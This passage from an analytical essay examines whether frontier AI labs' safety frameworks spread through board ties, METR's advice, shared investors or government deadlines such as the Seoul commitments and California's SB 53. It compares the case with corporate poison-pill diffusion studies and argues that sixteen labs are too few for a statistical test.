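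METR's later work suggests that advice alone can be enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* thanks METR for its expertise, and G42 says it built its framework with METR and another nonprofit, SaferAI. Christiano had left Anthropic's Trust for a government job before either company published its framework. But both companies faced government pressure that was weaker or absent when Anthropic acted, so having him as a trustee may still have made Anthropic act sooner.

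METR's role resembles that of the law firms that recommended the poison pill to their clients. METR, then called ARC Evals, built no frontier models, so it had no framework of its own to adopt. Davis's method would therefore have counted no ties between Anthropic and adopters in September 2023. A study that counted only shared directors would miss METR's influence.

METR also has contacts at many more labs than any director does. It reports working on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Together with G42, that makes half of the twelve adopters, though some of this work may have come after they published their frameworks. METR also uses its web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the published frameworks, to offer sample drafts and help to any lab that wants them.

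### Directors and former colleagues elsewhere

The two OpenAI directors with posts at safety or policy organizations lost their seats in November 2023, a month before OpenAI published its framework. They may have encouraged it, since OpenAI (2023) said on October 26, while they were still on the board, that it was developing one. But OpenAI continued the work after they left, so its managers evidently wanted it too.

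Among the adopters, OpenAI and Microsoft came closest to having an ordinary interlock. Their shared director left OpenAI's board in early 2023, before either company had a framework. A Microsoft executive later attended OpenAI's board meetings as an observer and could have told Microsoft how OpenAI's framework was working.

But Microsoft had sources of information other than that executive. In a 2023 reply to the British government, Microsoft described its close work with OpenAI and referred to the policy OpenAI was still writing. Microsoft published its own framework only after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul, and companies with no seat at OpenAI did the same.

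The best-known moves between organizations could not have spread a framework, because they happened before any existed. Christiano and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by 2021. Allan Dafoe, one of the leaders of Google DeepMind's framework, had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI before joining the company.

They did take with them a belief that dangerous models were coming and that labs should prepare for them. Labs that hired from the same circle could therefore adopt frameworks at about the same time without influencing each other.

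### Copying from public documents

From late September 2023, anyone could read both Anthropic's policy and the ARC Evals description. OpenAI acknowledged in its own framework the "Responsible Scaling Policies" that others had published, linked to the ARC Evals description, and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Google DeepMind cited METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government in the first footnote of its framework. By April 2026 the framework had reached version 3.1, which again cited rivals' documents and METR's list.

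These citations are better evidence than researchers usually have about corporate boards, because they show that the later adopters knew about the earlier frameworks. But a lab might have acted even without those frameworks, and a company may cite a rival out of courtesy or to make its own policy look like standard practice.

The labs seem to have borrowed the general approach more than the details. Anthropic assigns each model a safety level, loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and higher levels require stricter precautions. OpenAI rated models separately in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion, and promised to release only those that scored "medium" or below after safeguards were added. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" and aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold.

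A lab copied the practice of deciding in advance which capabilities would trigger which precautions, and then chose its own triggers. This is close to what Westphal and colleagues called second-order imitation.

### Investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic

Investors can also connect rival labs. WIRED's June 2026 analysis, *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, found that about 90 firms had invested in both companies, making up about 42 percent of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. These figures are roughly consistent with The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), which reported about 230 investors in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic.

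An investor in both labs who liked Anthropic's framework could have pressed OpenAI to write one. WIRED counted investments made over several years, though, so much of the overlap may be more recent than the first frameworks. In late 2024, when both labs had had frameworks for at least nine months, OpenAI was still trying to limit the overlap. Clark reported in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round to stop backing Anthropic and several other rivals.

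Most of these investors probably had little influence. Kyle Stanford of PitchBook, the company whose data WIRED used, said that an investor with a tiny stake sees less inside information and has less power over a company's direction. Madrona Ventures acquired shares in both labs by accident, when each bought a startup that Madrona had backed.

Amazon is a more plausible channel because it has invested in both labs and builds its own models. It published a framework after both labs did, but it had promised in Seoul to publish one, as had companies that had invested in neither lab.

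WIRED compared only one pair of labs, which is too few to show whether labs with overlapping investors tend to have similar policies. A study of pairs would need the same count of overlapping investors for each of the 190 possible pairs among 20 developers. It would also have the same problems as Mizruchi's research on bank ties.

### Deadlines set by governments

Governments repeatedly asked many labs for the same thing at once. In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on October 27, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. All six had a full framework by March 2025.

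On the same day, the government recommended "responsible capability scaling", which was essentially ARC Evals' idea. Google DeepMind later used the government's phrase in its framework, while OpenAI had used ARC Evals' term, so the idea may have reached them by different routes. ARC Evals had noted in September that the technology secretary was already discussing responsible scaling. The government may therefore have helped to spread ARC Evals' idea, whereas the Household ruling only made an existing device safer to adopt.

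The most important deadline came from the Seoul summit. On May 21, 2024, 16 companies promised in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, perhaps with the summit in mind. Meta and G42 published theirs in the week before the French summit.

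The pace of adoption fits this deadline closely. Three companies published frameworks in the eight months before Seoul, nine in the ten months after it, and none in the nine months after that. If frameworks had spread mainly through board ties or imitation, it would be odd for adoption to stop so suddenly with many signers still left to adopt one. According to METR, eight of the 20 signers (the original 16 and four that joined later) still had no full framework in December 2025.

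Thirteen of the original signers had no framework when they signed, and only seven of them had published one by the end of 2025. The deadline applied to all thirteen, so it does not explain which of them published, but a tie could have made a difference. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both based in Abu Dhabi and made the same promise, but only G42, which worked with METR, published a framework. METR's help may have led G42 to publish, or G42 may have asked for help because it had already decided to publish.

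New laws will make later adoptions harder to interpret, because a large lab that publishes its first framework now may simply be obeying the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 1, 2027.

### How the setting differs from the corporate studies

The table compares safety frameworks with the poison pill.

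| | Poison pills | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of organizations | The Fortune 500 | 20 signers of the Seoul commitments |
| Who decides | The board, at a single meeting | Mostly managers and technical staff, with varying board involvement |
| How public the practice is | Public, but private advice was useful while its legality was uncertain | The full text is public, but how well it works is mostly private |
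| Are the tied bodies alike? | Yes, both are large companies that could adopt a pill | No, most safety organizations build no frontier models |

Most of these differences make a director's influence weaker or harder to detect. Unlike a poison pill, a framework requires researchers to design tests and managers to accept delays. Google DeepMind named eight people who developed its framework and seven executives and research leaders who oversaw the work. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Anthropic's framework is closest to the pill, because its board formally approved it.

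Anyone can download a framework, so a lab also doesn't need a director to hear about one. A director could add private experience of using one. METR worried from the start that tests might miss real dangers or constantly raise false alarms, and someone on one lab's board might know how often either happened. This information is more likely to affect how a lab revises or applies its framework than whether it has one.

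The labs compete, so antitrust law mostly prevents them from sharing directors. Their board ties are instead to nonprofits and think tanks, which usually have no framework to adopt, so Davis's main measure, the number of ties to earlier adopters, would be zero for nearly every lab. Researchers could count indirect ties, where two labs are connected to the same safety organization. But the labs may have those connections because they already shared the organization's concerns, which is the selection problem again.

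### Why 16 labs are too few

Suppose that eight of the original Seoul signers had a tie that favored adoption and eight did not, and that tied labs had a 42 percent chance of adopting a framework within a year and untied labs a 28 percent chance. These are the rates from the earlier illustration based on Davis's estimate for poison pills. We would expect 8 × 0.42 ≈ 3.4 adopters in the tied group and 8 × 0.28 ≈ 2.2 in the untied group, so a typical result would be three tied adopters and two untied ones.

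Chance often produces a gap of that size. If ties made no difference and every lab had a 35 percent chance of adopting, the tied group would have at least one more adopter than the untied group about 40 percent of the time. The tied group would also fail to have more adopters about 37 percent of the time if ties had the assumed effect.

With so few labs, only a very lopsided result would be statistically significant. If no untied lab adopted a framework, at least five of the eight tied labs would have to adopt one for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided Fisher's exact test. At the assumed rates, the study would find a significant advantage for tied labs only about 3 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of finding one would require roughly 180 labs in each group, or almost 350 in each with the more cautious estimate of 38 percent adoption among tied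 labs.

Waiting longer would not help much. If the yearly rates stayed the same for three years, about six tied labs and five untied ones would have adopted a framework. The calculation also overstates how much the data can show, because it treats each lab's decision as independent. Companies that faced the same Seoul deadline tended to act together, so the 16 labs' decisions provide less information than 16 independent ones would.

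### What a better test would need

Researchers could learn more from what the frameworks contain than from whether they exist. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found large differences between them. It estimates that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median. A study of ties could try to explain these scores using dated lists of each lab's directors, trustees, observers, advisers and investors.

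Revisions to the frameworks would add more events to study. Meta's first framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and its later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also covers loss of control over AI. Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver had already addressed that risk or a closely related one. A researcher could check whether anyone connected to those companies, or to METR, advised Meta between those two versions. The additional events would still come from only about a dozen companies, so the analysis would need something like Mizruchi's permutation test.

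Because there are so few labs, researchers could also interview most of the frameworks' main drafters and compare successive drafts to see when each provision appeared and who proposed it. People might not remember where an idea came from, but the drafts would provide a check.

Separating a tie's effect from selection would take a natural experiment. Because SB 53 covers only large developers, researchers could examine whether small labs with ties to those developers adopted frameworks sooner than other small labs. Foroughi and colleagues did much the same with state laws on shareholder lawsuits. However, most of the obvious large developers already had frameworks, so SB 53 could not have caused them to adopt one. Ahn and colleagues found the same weakness in the shareholder lawsuit study.

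SB 53 may have had more effect on what the frameworks contain. It requires the developers it covers to describe their capability thresholds, and in December 2025 METR found no such thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. If the law forced a company to add thresholds, researchers could check whether a smaller lab tied to that company then added them too.

A new conflict-of-interest rule might provide a better experiment. Suppose a government barred anyone who works for a model evaluator from holding a seat at a lab, starting on a fixed date. Some labs would lose a director, trustee or observer for reasons unrelated to their safety plans. Researchers could then compare how closely those labs and others followed the evaluator's recommendations when they next revised their plans. The evaluator would have to keep advising all the labs as before, or researchers couldn't separate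 the effect of losing the seat from the effect of losing the advice. Since the rule would probably remove only a few people, the study could detect only a large effect.
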